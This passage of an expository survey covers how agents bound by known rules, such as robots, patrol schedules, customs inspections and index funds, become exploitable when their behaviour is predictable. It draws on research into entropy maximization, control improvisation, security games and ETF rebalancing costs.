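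Permitted traces are harder to count when an agent's options depend on where it is. Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, measured how much a known task reveals about the path of a simulated robot on a grid. They gave the robot five increasingly restrictive tasks. In the first, it had to reach a target square and stay there without ever entering a forbidden one. The second added a square that it had to visit on the way. Each later task added another, until the fifth required four squares in a fixed order. For each task, they calculated the movement probabilities that maximized the entropy of the robot's path while ensuring that it was certain to complete the task.

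An observer who knew the task and the probability of each move tried to work out each move by asking yes-no questions, which Savas and colleagues call probes, starting with the most likely move. This takes 2.25 probes on average if four moves are equally likely, 1.5 if one has probability 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, and none if only one move is possible.

The robot had to finish within 33 steps on average. As the tasks became more restrictive, the entropy of its path fell, and so did the number of probes the observer needed. That number was far lower for the last two tasks than for the first three, because the last two forced the robot along an S-shaped route with little time to vary it. The robot needed at least 33 steps on average to complete the fifth task.

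The time limit matters as much as the list of squares. Without a time limit, none of the five tasks would have limited the entropy, because the robot could always have wandered longer before finishing. In a separate test on another grid, the robot followed only the shortest paths when it had to finish in the minimum time, about 14 steps on average, but used many other routes when it was allowed 60.

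Savas and colleagues also tested how predictability changes with the required chance of success. They randomly generated an environment with 200 locations, including three unsafe ones and one target. At each location the agent could choose from five actions with partly random results. Even the best strategy reached the target safely only 75% of the time. The observer needed fewer probes when the required success rate was close to that maximum than when it was lower. To succeed as often as possible, the agent has to take the best action almost everywhere, but a lower requirement lets it use worse actions too.

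This was a single random environment, so the effect may be larger or smaller in others. If an agent has many equally reliable ways to do its job, a stricter requirement may reveal little about which one it will choose. For example, a purchasing agent can reduce its chance of paying a stranger from 1% to zero and still choose freely among twelve suppliers.

All these observers knew the task from the start. An observer who doesn't know it may be able to infer it from the agent's movements. Hibbard, Savas and colleagues (2019) try to reduce this leak in *Minimizing the Information Leakage Regarding High-Level Task Specifications*.

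### Why averages mislead

Entropy is an average over outcomes, so it can be high even when one guess has a good chance of succeeding. Suppose the purchasing agent pays a particular $400 invoice with probability one half, and otherwise makes one of about a million other payments, all equally likely. The entropy is about 11 bits, the same as for a choice among 2,048 equally likely payments. But a fraudster who bets on the $400 invoice will be right half the time, while a bet on any one of the 2,048 payments would be right about once in 2,048 attempts.

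An average over days or situations can hide even more, because a property may leave many actions open in nearly every situation and still force a single action in a rare one. An observer has to wait for that situation to arise by chance, but an adversary may be able to cause it.

Suppose the purchasing agent plans to bid for used printers at a 3 p.m. auction, and a rival bidder knows about its $1,000 daily cap. At noon, the rival sells the agent $1,000 worth of paper at a fair price. The agent now can't spend anything until midnight, so the rival knows the agent won't bid. If the agent's choices have an entropy of 10 bits on each of the other 249 working days of the year and zero on this one, the yearly average is 9.96 bits a day. The agent can therefore have a high average entropy and still be predictable on the one day a rival chooses.

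Some researchers use worst-case requirements instead. *You Don't Know When I Will Arrive* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) requires that an intruder can never be certain, a chosen number of steps ahead, exactly when a robot will finish its task. In the paper's example, a robot collects a message in region 2 of a building and broadcasts it from region 6. The intruder knows the robot's rule and current location, but has only one chance to hack into the broadcast.

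If the robot goes from region 1 to 2, then 3, then 6, the intruder knows from the start that the robot will reach region 6 in exactly three steps. The robot can instead leave region 2 through one of two doors so close together that the robot can't be sure which one it will go through. One leads to region 4 and the other to region 5. From region 5 the robot goes straight to region 6, but from region 4 it may go to region 6 directly or through region 5. At the start, the intruder can't tell whether the trip will take three steps or four. Once the robot is in region 5, the intruder knows it will reach region 6 on the next step, so the route protects only against longer forecasts.

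This requirement identifies situations that an average would hide, but it doesn't account for probabilities. A robot that arrives in three steps 99% of the time would meet the requirement, even though its arrival time is predictable enough for most intruders.

### From a forecast to a profit

Predicting an action helps an adversary only if they can act on the prediction. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) describes how to account for this with a gain function, which specifies what the adversary gains from each of their own actions for each possible value of the secret. The threat is the expected gain from the adversary's best action. In the auction, the rival's gain depends on how much cheaper the printers are without the agent's bid. On a day with no auction, the rival gains nothing from the same forecast.

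The border crossing shows how much the adversary's options matter. Suppose all 252 schedules are equally likely, and a smuggler wants to bring one truck across within the ten days. Each morning, the smuggler knows which days the agent has inspected so far and decides whether to go.

If the cargo will spoil and the smuggler has to cross at some point, watching doesn't help. *The lost boarding pass, and other practical problems* (2019) presents the same problem as a card game. A player turns over a shuffled deck one card at a time and must say "Red Now" exactly once, winning if the next card is red. Every strategy wins with probability one half. Whatever the player has seen so far, the next card and the bottom card are equally likely to be red, so the player might as well bet on the bottom card, which is red half the time. For the same reason, the smuggler gets through half the time, however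 they choose the day.

If the smuggler can call off the trip, however, they can wait until the agent has used up its five inspections and then cross without risk. The last day has no inspection in half of the schedules, so the smuggler gets through half the time and the agent never catches them. Against a daily coin toss, they would also get through half the time, but the agent would catch them the other half.

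In the remaining schedules, on some morning the number of inspections left equals the number of days left. The agent then has to inspect every day until the end, and the smuggler can predict this with certainty. These forced inspections are harmless because the smuggler can only use the forecast to stay at home, which is what the agency wants. The danger comes when the rule forbids any more inspections, so the agent is forced not to inspect.

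An inspector can take this into account. Suppose losing a truck costs the smuggler as much as a successful crossing earns. If all schedules are equally likely, a smuggler who waits still expects to earn half the value of a crossing. Von Stengel's formulas for this case give a schedule that also uses five inspections but cuts the expected profit to about a fifth of a crossing's value. The agent saves inspections for later, inspecting with probability 40% instead of 50% on the first day and 80% on the last.

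The new schedule has an entropy of 7.34 bits, compared with 7.98 when all schedules are equally likely. It is more predictable by that measure and much less profitable to exploit. Before the ten days begin, anyone can predict an inspection on the last day with 80% accuracy, but knowing this won't help an adversary get a truck across the border.

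## Can an agent keep a guarantee and still be hard to predict?

An agent can keep a guarantee and still be hard to predict if the guarantee leaves it several acceptable actions and it chooses among them at random. The customs agent did this with its five inspections in ten days. How well this works depends on what the opponent can see. Game theory gives an exact answer when the opponent knows the agent's probabilities but not the results of its random draws.

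### An opponent who knows the odds

In matching pennies, an agent and an opponent each lay down a covered penny, and then both pennies are revealed. The opponent wins $1 if the pennies show the same side, and the agent wins $1 if they differ.

If the agent always plays heads, an opponent who knows this also plays heads and wins every round. If the agent plays heads with probability 0.7, the opponent should still play heads, which wins 70% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average profit of 40 cents per round. If the agent plays heads with probability 0.5, the opponent averages zero whatever they do. The agent could make this strategy public without doing any worse, but it would lose every round if the opponent saw its penny before choosing.

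In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that a similar strategy exists in every two-player game with a finite number of options where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each such game has a value, and one player has a mixed strategy that earns at least that much on average against any opponent, even one who has read the strategy in advance. The other player has a mixed strategy that keeps the first player's average gain from exceeding that value.

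The best odds for a random choice are often uneven. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two safes, which hold $2,000 and $1,000, and a thief will try one of them. If the guard tosses a fair coin, the thief goes for the larger safe and expects $1,000. If the guard watches the larger safe two thirds of the time, the thief expects $667 from either safe. Like the improved inspection schedule, the second strategy is slightly more predictable, but it cuts the expected loss by a third.

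A rule can remove this protection if the opponent knows about it. If the agent in matching pennies may never play tails, the opponent wins every round. If the guard has orders never to leave the larger safe, the thief takes $1,000 from the other one every time. But the agent loses nothing if the rule forbids only actions that its best mixed strategy never uses.

### Random choice within a hard rule

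Adding random moves to a program can easily break its rules. Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Control Improvisation*, describe how to build programs that act randomly without doing so. The idea came from software that improvises variations on a melody, which has to respect the style of the music without playing the same tune every time. Their problem has three requirements:

- a hard constraint, which every sequence of actions must satisfy;
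- a soft constraint, which the sequence must satisfy with probability at least 1 − ε;
- a randomness constraint, which says that no single sequence may have a probability above ρ.

One of their examples can be read as an inspection schedule, where 1 is a day with an inspection and 0 is a day without one. The hard constraint forbids inspections on two consecutive days, which leaves five three-day schedules: 000, 001, 010, 100 and 101. The soft constraint is that the schedule differs from 001 on at most one day. Of the five, only 000, 001 and 101 meet it.

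If ε is zero, the agent can use only those three schedules, so at least one of them has a probability of 1/3 or more. If ε is 1/4, the agent can add the schedule 100 and choose evenly among the four, which lowers ρ to 1/4.

In general, Fremont and colleagues show that a suitable program exists exactly when two conditions hold:

number of sequences that satisfy the hard constraint ≥ 1/ρ

number of sequences that satisfy both constraints ≥ (1 − ε)/ρ

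If no sequence may have a probability above 1/4, it takes at least four sequences to reach a total of 1. Likewise, there must be enough sequences that satisfy both constraints for their probabilities to total at least 1 − ε without any of them exceeding the limit.

### Keeping options open against an adversary

Counting the acceptable sequences is not enough when an adversary's moves affect which ones remain possible. A thousand acceptable sequences are little use to an agent if the adversary can block all but one. *Reactive Control Improvisation* (Fremont and Seshia, 2018) therefore replaces the count with width, the number of acceptable sequences that the agent can keep possible whatever the adversary does. If the width is zero, the agent cannot guarantee that it will satisfy the constraint.

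A counter that starts at zero illustrates width. The agent and the adversary take turns, making two moves each, and each move raises the counter by one, lowers it by one or leaves it unchanged. The hard constraint is that the counter stays between −2 and 2.

We can calculate the width backward from the end. Each permitted final value counts as one sequence. On the adversary's turn, the width is the smallest of the widths that its possible moves would leave. On the agent's turn, the width is the sum of the widths that its possible moves would leave, because the agent can mix its moves.

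| Stage | Counter at −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Before the adversary's second move | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Before the agent's second move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Before the adversary's first move | – | 1 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Before the agent's first move | – | – | 4 | – | – |

For example, if the counter is at 2 before the adversary's second move, the adversary can raise it to 3 and break the rule, so the width is zero. If the counter is at 1 before the agent's second move, the agent can move to 0, 1 or 2, with widths of 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 2. At the start, the widths after the agent's three possible moves add up to 4.

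The soft constraint is that the counter should end at zero or above. The same calculation gives a width of only 1, because the agent can guarantee this ending only by moving up to 1 and then returning to 1 whatever the adversary does.

The two conditions for a suitable program are the same, with widths in place of counts. With ε and ρ both at 1/2, the agent needs widths of at least 2 and 1, and it has 4 and 1. If ρ falls to 1/3, the second requirement rises to 1.5 and the problem has no solution. The agent would have to end at zero or above with probability at least 1/2, but the adversary could leave it only one sequence that ends there, and the probability of that sequence would exceed the cap of 1/3.

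The agent can use the widths to choose its moves. If it chose its first move with probability proportional to the width that the move leaves, it would go up, stay or go down with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. To satisfy the soft constraint as well, Fremont and Seshia's method gives more weight to the sequence that ends at zero or above. The probabilities become 1/2 for going up, 1/3 for staying and 1/6 for going down.

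In a test of the method, a simulated surveillance drone shared a 7 × 7 grid with a possibly hostile drone. The surveillance drone had to visit four locations within 30 moves without a collision. It also had to have at least a 3/4 probability of visiting none of the four twice. The other drone could not enter those locations or one further square. The smallest possible ρ was 2.2 × 10⁻¹², so the surveillance drone had at least 450 billion acceptable flights available whatever the other drone did. It never collided in eight simulated flights, four against a drone that chased it and four against one that flew in a loop.

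The calculation is fast when a program with a small, fixed memory can check the rules. It is PSPACE-hard when the rules are written in temporal logic, but finding any strategy that always obeys such rules is also PSPACE-hard, so requiring randomness does not move the problem into a harder complexity class.

### What the cap leaves predictable

A cap of 2.2 × 10⁻¹² limits how well someone can guess the whole flight in advance, but most adversaries can watch the flight as it happens. If a drone chose each of its first 20 moves at random from four equally likely directions, every flight would have a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹³. The last ten moves could then follow a public timetable without breaking the cap.

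The example with the counter has the same weakness. In one of Fremont and Seshia's strategies for it, the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to go up or down first, and then always moves back toward 1 or −1. No sequence has a probability above 1/2, but anyone who sees the first move can predict the agent's response to anything the adversary does.

Sequences can also differ in ways that don't matter to an adversary. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (Gittis, Vin and Fremont, 2022) describes a patrol robot that can go through either of two rooms. There are a million paths through the larger room and a thousand through the smaller one. If the robot chooses evenly among all the paths, nobody can guess which one it will take. But a burglar needs to know only the room, and the robot will go through the larger one 99.9% of the time.

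They solve this by labeling each path with the feature that matters, here the room, and setting upper and lower limits on the probability of each label. The designer therefore has to know what an adversary would want to predict. For the purchasing agent, the label might be the supplier if the adversary is a seller, or the day of payment if the adversary is a fraudster.

Random events outside the agent can satisfy the cap too. Suppose the purchasing agent pays every invoice as soon as it arrives, and invoices arrive unpredictably. Any particular sequence of invoices and payments is very unlikely, yet someone who can read the agent's inbox can predict every payment. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by replacing the cap with a minimum causal entropy. Causal entropy is the sum, over all steps, of how uncertain the agent's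 next action is to someone who has seen everything so far. The purchasing agent's causal entropy is zero. The measure suits cases where an adversary watches the agent, but because it is a total, it can be high even when a few steps are completely predictable.

### The curse of correlation

A team of agents can reveal information that no single agent would. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2018) describes two rangers who protect a conservation area. The area is divided into four cells, and the day into morning, noon and afternoon. The rangers' managers have chosen the probability that each cell has a ranger in each period. A standard scheduling program achieves these probabilities by drawing one of three daily plans at random.

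A poacher who knows the plans watches the top-left cell in the morning. If a ranger is there, the rangers must be using the third plan, which leaves two cells empty in the afternoon. If no ranger is there, they are using the first or second plan, and both leave the bottom-left cell empty in the afternoon. Either way, the poacher has found a safe place to hunt, even though the managers' probabilities looked reasonable for every cell.

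Xu and colleagues call this the curse of correlation, and they prove that a defender can't remove it completely. Suppose two guards protect two of four targets, with all pairs equally likely. Each target has a guard half the time, so an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about each. If the observer sees a guard at target 1, each of the other three has the remaining guard with probability 1/3. If target 1 has no guard, each of the others has one with probability 2/3. Either way, the uncertainty about each of the other targets falls to 0.92 bits, and the sum for the three falls from 3 bits to 2.75.

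The general proof uses the same idea. When all the guards are on duty, finding one at a target means that fewer are left for the rest, so the probability of a guard must change for at least one other target. Entropy plotted against probability is a curve that bends downward, so if an observation can move a probability up or down, the average entropy afterwards is lower than before. The only exceptions are targets that always or never have a guard, because an observer learns nothing by watching them.

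This is the same kind of leak as in the ten-day inspection quota, where each inspection changed the odds for the remaining days. The leak is small in the four-target example but was much worse for the rangers, because they used only three plans.

### Maximum entropy as a remedy

Xu and colleagues recommend keeping the probability of a guard at each target unchanged and choosing the highest-entropy way of achieving those probabilities. The rangers would then use a great many plans instead of three, so an attacker who saw one cell would learn much less about the others. The defender doesn't need to know which target an attacker is watching, and can add the method to an existing scheduling system.

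The condition about keeping the probabilities matters because entropy alone is a poor guide. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four targets and two guards. If someone attacks target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if a guard is there and loses 2 otherwise. For targets 3 and 4, the defender gains 2 if a guard is there and loses 1 otherwise. The attacker knows the probability of each possible schedule and may also be able to see whether one target has a guard. The table gives the defender's average result for three schedules from the paper and for an even choice among all six pairs of targets.

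| Targets with a guard | Entropy | Attacker sees nothing | Attacker sees target 1 | Attacker sees target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 with probability 2/3, otherwise 3 and 4 | 0.92 bits | 0 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| Any pair, with the same probability for each target as above | 2.34 bits | 0 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| Any pair, all equally likely | 2.58 bits | −0.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| Always 1, plus 2 (probability 5/9), 3 (2/9) or 4 (2/9) | 1.44 bits | −0.33 | −0.33 | −1.44 |

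The even choice has the highest entropy but the worst results because it sends too few guards to the targets where an attack does the most damage. If the attacker sees target 1, the best schedule always guards that target, even though its entropy is much lower than that of the other two schedules that use many pairs. But this schedule does badly if the attacker sees target 2. The schedule in the second row does not worsen the results if nobody is watching and limits the damage in both other cases, which is the main argument for the maximum-entropy remedy.

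Experiments support this argument. In random games with 20 targets and six guards, Xu and colleagues compared their remedy with a method that calculates the best defense against a particular leak. That method did better only when the defender knew exactly which target the attacker could see. It did worse when the defender's information was inaccurate, or when the attacker tricked the defender into expecting a leak that didn't exist.

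They also simulated patrols by two rangers over nine cells, in which the attacker could watch some cells in the first period and strike in the last. Even when the attacker could watch six cells, the remedy kept the attacker's gains close to what they would have been with no watching. A standard program that used few schedules did worse as the attacker watched more cells. Results also improved with more periods, because it became harder to predict where the rangers would finish from where they started. An attacker who could watch until just before striking would probably do better than in these simulations.

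Finding the maximum-entropy schedule is #P-hard in general, even with only two periods, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to some very difficult puzzles. Xu and colleagues found fast methods for two practical cases, including one with a small, fixed number of patrollers, where a program can work through the periods in order. With two patrollers, nine cells and nine periods, the program takes a few seconds.

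The other case is assigning air marshals to round-trip flights. In simulations with 100 flights, the maximum-entropy program produced 99,997 different schedules in 100,000 draws, while the standard program produced an average of 53. In 2018, a version of the software was being tested for the US Federal Air Marshal Service.

### What unpredictability costs

Some of the agent's options are usually better than others, so choosing at random tends to worsen its performance. Suppose only one of two actions will complete a task. If the agent has to succeed 80% of the time, its choice can have up to 0.72 bits of entropy, but if it has to succeed 95% of the time, the limit falls to 0.29. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give an algorithm that calculates this trade-off for longer tasks, so a designer can choose a balance between success rate and entropy.

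Gittis and colleagues measured how much being unpredictable raised the average trip cost of a simulated delivery robot that had to recharge at one of three stations. When the robot had no reason to vary the station, it always used the easiest one to reach, and its average cost was 8.7. When it had to use each station 30% to 40% of the time, the average rose to 21.4. In the second case, the robot was also making its paths as random as possible within a cost limit of 30, so making only the choice of station unpredictable might have raised the average less.

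The benefit of unpredictability depends on what the adversary could lose. *Patrol Security Game*, by Yang, Weng and colleagues (2024), studies a thief who chooses when and where to strike and how long to stay. Suppose a guard protects four sites and can reach any of them in one minute. A thief collects $100 a minute until the guard arrives or the thief leaves.

If the guard visits the sites in a fixed order, the thief can start as the guard leaves and collect $300 in three minutes without risk. If the guard instead picks one of the four sites at random each minute, and the fine for getting caught is $1,000, the thief stays away. Each minute of stealing would bring in $100 but carry a one-in-four chance of the fine, which is an average of $250 in fines.

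If there is no fine, the random patrol has no advantage. The thief stays until the guard arrives, which takes four minutes on average with either patrol, and collects $400. If random trips between distant sites raised the average to six minutes, the thief would collect $600, and the guard would do better with the fixed route. Yang and colleagues proved a more general version. With no penalty, and when the patrol's next move depends only on its current location, the best patrol minimizes either the average time to reach a site or the average time to return to it, depending on what the attacker can see. With high penalties, more randomness helps. In their experiments, attackers gained less from patrols designed to balance speed and randomness than from patrols designed for only one of the two.

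A fully deterministic patrol is at a disadvantage against an attacker who wants to leave before the guard returns, but not against one who has nothing to fear from getting caught. This qualifies the common view, found in *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025), that such a patrol is at an obvious disadvantage against an intelligent attacker.

Le, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *Random Walks with Traversal Costs*, try to find patrols that are both efficient and hard to anticipate. Their "surprise index" divides the standard deviation of the patrol's arrival times by their average. The fixed route in the example scores 0, and the random patrol scores 0.87.

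However, a patrol can have a high score and still be easy to predict. Suppose a guard returns to a site after one minute 90% of the time and after 31 minutes otherwise. The average is again four minutes, and the index is 2.25. But a thief who guesses "one minute" is usually right, and if the guard has not returned by then, the thief knows that the site will be unguarded for another half hour.

None of these measures accounts for the difficulty others have in planning around an unpredictable agent. If the two delivery robots in the narrow corridor each toss a coin to choose a side, they block each other half the time. A fixed convention would prevent this but make both robots predictable. If they instead took their choices from a shared list of secret random numbers, they would always pass each other and outsiders couldn't predict which side each would take, but anyone who stole the list from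 one robot could predict both.

Sharing a secret is harder among strangers or competitors. For example, drone operators can hide their routes from one another only by reserving more airspace than they need.

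## Where have known rules been exploited in practice?

An index fund aims to match a published list of stocks, such as the S&P 500. When the index's operator announces that it will add a stock on Friday, traders know that the funds will have to buy it. They can buy the stock first and sell it to the funds at a higher price. Many funds publish their holdings every day, so researchers can measure what this costs the funds, which is rarely possible for other known rules.

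### A purchase announced five days ahead

Li's *Should Passive Investors Actively Manage Their Trades?* studied 732 exchange-traded funds (ETFs), funds whose own shares trade on a stock exchange. All tracked indices and invested mainly in US stocks. Li compared the funds' published holdings from one day to the next between 2012 and 2020 and found 122,492 cases in which a fund added or dropped a stock.

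About 56% of the funds tracked indices from large providers such as S&P and Russell, which announce changes at least five days ahead. These funds made the whole change on reconstitution day, the day the index changes. Their holdings do not show what time they traded, so Li calculated what each fund would have been worth that evening if it had traded at the day's opening, average or closing price. The values calculated from the closing price were closest to the funds' actual values. The index also uses the closing price, so a fund that trades at that price follows the index exactly.

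Li measured the cost of each trade by how far the price had moved against the fund over the previous five trading days. The average was 0.67%, so a fund that spent $1 million on a new stock could have bought the same shares for about $6,700 less five days earlier. Prices moved back by an average of 0.20% over the 20 days after the trade.

Investors gain by holding the stock before the funds need it. Li tested a strategy of buying the stocks that ETFs were about to buy most heavily, betting against those they were about to sell, and closing both positions on reconstitution day. It would have earned about 3.45% a year.

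Economists had predicted two opposite effects of announcing a trade. Admati and Pfleiderer argued in 1991 that an announcement can make a trade cheaper, because it shows that the buyer isn't acting on secret information. Brunnermeier and Pedersen argued in 2005 that other traders can exploit somebody who has to trade, by trading before them. Li's results suggest that the second effect was stronger for these funds.

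The 67 basis points are an imprecise measure of exploitation. Li calls the cost very large because an earlier study found that institutional orders averaging 2.4% of a stock's daily trading volume cost only 24 basis points, and the median ETF order was smaller, at about 1.1%. The mean ETF order was 4.6%, however, so the ETFs' orders were not clearly smaller than those in the earlier study. The price also reacts to trading by everyone who follows the index, and the ETFs' own orders made up only about a tenth of the unusual trading on reconstitution day.

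### Hiding the day or hiding the stock

The two other groups of funds in Li's study kept part of their plans secret.

| Funds | What outsiders know in advance | When the funds trade | Estimated saving per trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public index, daily holdings (56%) | The stocks and the day | At the close on reconstitution day | – |
| Public index, monthly holdings (7%) | The stocks | Over about ten days around reconstitution day | 34 basis points |
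| Fund's own index, daily holdings (37%) | Neither, officially | At the close on a single day | 14 to 30 basis points |

The second group consists of Vanguard ETFs, whose holdings Vanguard published only at the end of each month, with a 15-day delay. Li could not see their daily trades, but found 16 that tracked the same index as a BlackRock fund that published its holdings daily. Each pair's daily returns were almost perfectly correlated outside the quarterly rebalancing periods, but diverged from about five days before reconstitution day until five days after it. Li inferred from this that Vanguard was spreading out its trades.

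After adjusting for fees, the Vanguard funds outperformed their partners by 1.8 basis points a quarter, or 7.3 a year. Because funds replace only a small part of their portfolios each year, this equals 34 basis points per trade. Li found no such gap one month after each reconstitution day, when neither fund had an index change to make.

This saving came with a tracking error of 10.6 basis points a year for Vanguard's funds. Tracking error measures how much a fund's return varies around that of its index. If the yearly differences follow a bell curve with an average of 7.3 basis points and a standard deviation of 10.6, the fund will trail its index in about one year out of four. An investor who plans to hold the fund for 30 years would probably accept that, but a manager whose bonus depends on matching the index might not. People in the industry told Li that some managers are paid for keeping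 tracking error low.

This also shows that the fund's rule does not strictly force it to buy at the close on reconstitution day. Both funds in each pair promise to track the same index, but only one of them treats any deviation as a failure. A fund that must have zero tracking error has to buy at the close, but one allowed, say, 20 basis points a year has many possible trades.

The third group kept the list of stocks secret instead. For example, the Schwab 1000 ETF tracks an index that Schwab designed, whose returns are 99% correlated with those of the S&P 500. Schwab does not announce changes to the index in advance. Such funds could not spread a purchase over ten days and keep it secret, because US regulators required them to publish their holdings every day, which would have revealed the purchase after the first day.

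The often-quoted saving of 30 basis points for this group comes from comparing how far prices moved back in the 60 days after a trade. Over 20 days, the difference was 19. When Li compared the five days before the trade, the saving was 14. This is probably the better measure of the benefit of secrecy, because that is when other traders can get ahead of a public-index fund. A typical fund replaced 16% of its portfolio in a year, which means it sold 16% and bought 16%. A saving of 30 basis points per trade is therefore worth 0.16 × 2 × 30, or 9.6 basis points a year, while a saving of 14 is worth about 4.5.

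### How fair is the comparison?

The funds chose their own methods, so secrecy may not explain the whole difference. The average fund with its own index held about $0.4 billion, compared with $5.4 billion for the public-index funds that published daily. Li adjusted for the size of each trade and compared trades in the same stocks. But a fund with its own index may also pay less because nobody else has to buy the same stock that day. If many investors copied the Schwab index, its trades could become expensive even if Schwab still announced nothing.

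Investors also would not necessarily keep the saving. Funds with their own indices charged an average of 50 basis points a year, compared with 34 for the public-index funds. The 16-basis-point difference is larger than even the higher estimate of the yearly saving.

The Vanguard comparison is more convincing because both funds in a pair had to make the same changes, but it still compares two companies. In Gordon's *ETF industry hits back at claim index rebalances kill returns*, the consultant Herb Blank points out that Vanguard also lends out stocks, takes part in share offerings and uses derivatives to reduce its costs. Income from lending stocks all year would not produce a gap that appears only around reconstitution day, but a well-timed derivative could.

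Other people in the industry told Gordon that index funds are less mechanical than Li suggests. Brett Pybus of BlackRock said the firm may trade before, on or after the day of an index change, and away from the close. Timo Pfeiffer of Solactive, an index provider, said funds can spread out their trades or have an investment bank guarantee them the closing price. In Li's holdings data, however, the US funds that published daily did almost all their trading in a changed stock on one day, so they seem to have spread their trades very little. A guaranteed closing price would not avoid the cost, because the price has already risen by the close.

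Pybus's other objection is harder to dismiss. When a fund publishes its holdings, traders can easily check whether the fund's shares are correctly priced. This narrows the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell the shares, and Pybus said the benefit largely makes up for the returns lost in rebalancing. Li's comparison omits this benefit because it covers only what happens inside the fund. The benefit would matter most to investors who trade often. Someone who buys once and holds for decades faces the gap only when buying and selling, but bears the rebalancing cost every year.

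Pfeiffer nevertheless accepted the rough size of the problem. Solactive's own research on indices of large US companies had found a cost of about nine basis points a year. Pfeiffer wants the big index providers to spread their changes across the calendar so fewer funds have to trade on the same day.

### An effect that shrank while the rule stayed public

A known, forced purchase is not always expensive. Greenwood and Sammon (2025), in *The Disappearing Index Effect*, found that stocks joining the S&P 500 in the 1990s gained an average of 7.4% more than the market. Over the following decades the gain fell to less than 1%, even though funds tracking the index grew enormously.

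This is consistent with Li's figure of 67 basis points, which is also less than 1%. Li's estimate is more precise because it covers far more trades and hundreds of indices. But the decline shows that the cost depends on much more than whether outsiders know the rule.

In an earlier version of the study, Greenwood and Sammon (2022) considered several explanations, including that forced sales increasingly offset the forced purchases. S&P also runs an index of medium-sized companies, and by the 2010s over 80% of the stocks joining the S&P 500 came from it, up from about 40% in the 1990s. When such a stock moves up, funds tracking the medium-sized index have to sell it just as S&P 500 funds have to buy it. In the late 2010s, stocks that moved up lost 2.3% on average, while those from outside that index still gained 2.2%.

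Another explanation is competition among the traders who supply the stock. Some banks now have specialist teams for index changes. If one trader expects to make 5% by buying early and selling to the funds, others will do the same, and their competition reduces the profit. Announcing the changes may help, because potential sellers then know when the funds will buy. Greenwood and Sammon also found some signs that traders now buy likely additions before the announcement. If so, part of the cost has moved to an earlier date, where a five-day measure such as Li's would miss it.

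Very short notice can be worse for index funds than long notice. Index providers sometimes fast-track newly listed companies into their indices. Mellon's *Market Observations* reports research by Murray and Sammon in which such companies gained 5% more than expected before they joined, then lost most of that extra gain in the following weeks. Traders know that index funds must buy, but potential sellers have little time to build up a supply of shares.

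SpaceX became an extreme case in June 2026, as it prepared to list its shares. *拉高股价？SpaceX上市15天后，预计指数基金将持有30%流通股！*, a report by 赵 on a Chinese financial news site, relayed an estimate from the forecasting firm Intropic that index investors would hold about 30% of the company's tradable shares 15 days after listing, compared with 4% under the older, slower rules. Intropic also warned of a feedback loop. The amount that funds must buy depends on the company's market value on a certain date, so traders who buy before then in anticipation of the forced purchase can also enlarge it by raising that value.

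One estimate in Mellon puts the yearly cost of index changes at about 0.05% for the S&P 500 but closer to 1.5% for indices of small companies, whose shares are harder to buy in large amounts.

### What other work in 2025 adds

*On the hidden costs of passive investing* (Tasitsiomi, 2025) models the contest between a fund and a trader who knows what the fund must buy. In the main example, the fund needs 5 million shares of a $50 stock within ten days. Each purchase raises the price, and part of the increase is permanent while the rest lasts only as long as the buying. The fund minimizes a combination of its costs and its tracking error, and the trader buys shares early to sell to the fund on the last day.

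If the fund cares only about cost, it buys steadily, which saves about 750 basis points compared with buying everything on the last day and adds only about 3 basis points of tracking error. If it cares a lot about tracking error, it waits. The trader then buys more shares than they intend to sell to the fund, which pushes up the price, and begins selling the surplus a day or two before the end. In one such case, the fund pays about 78 basis points more than if it had bought everything over the last day.

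These numbers are much too large to be estimates for real funds. The model assumes that buying all 5 million shares in one day adds about $5, or 10%, to the price, and it has only one trader, so no rival can undercut the trader. Tasitsiomi describes the aim as finding the order of magnitude, but Li's measured cost was about a tenth as large as the model's saving. The model is more useful for explaining why a small tolerance for tracking error can be so valuable. That tolerance lets the fund start buying before the trader has driven up the price.

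Funds that hold both stocks and bonds have a similar problem. Suppose a pension fund must keep 60% of its money in stocks. It starts with $60 million in stocks and $40 million in bonds, and then stocks rise by 10%. Stocks are now $66 million of its $106 million, so it must sell $2.4 million of stock to return to 60%. Anyone who knows the target and follows stock prices can work this out without an announcement.

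Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone (*The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing*, 2025) found that when funds hold too much in stocks and have to sell, stock prices fall by 17 basis points over the next day. They estimate that current rebalancing practices cost investors about $16 billion a year and let some traders profit by trading before the funds do. A fund with a 60% stock target could keep that target and make its sales harder to predict by allowing a range, such as 58% to 62%, and varying the day it returns to 60%.

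An index fund's rule of matching its index would lose it some money even if nobody could see its trades. The investment research site Alpha Architect describes a January 2025 study by Sammon and Shim of how funds respond when companies issue shares or buy them back. To keep matching the index, funds buy more of a company that issues shares and sell some of one that buys them back. Companies tend to issue shares when the price is high and buy them back when it is low, so the funds buy high and sell low.

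### Cars that always stop

If a robotaxi always yields to people in the road, a pedestrian can step in front of it to make it stop, then cross without waiting. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball treated this as a version of the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way.

Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 point by crossing at once and loses 1,000 by being hit. The pedestrian should then step out only if the chance that the driver fails to stop is below about one in a thousand. A human driver may be drunk or looking at a phone, so the pedestrian can't be that sure. If a car is certain to stop, the pedestrian should always go, so on a busy street that car might hardly move.

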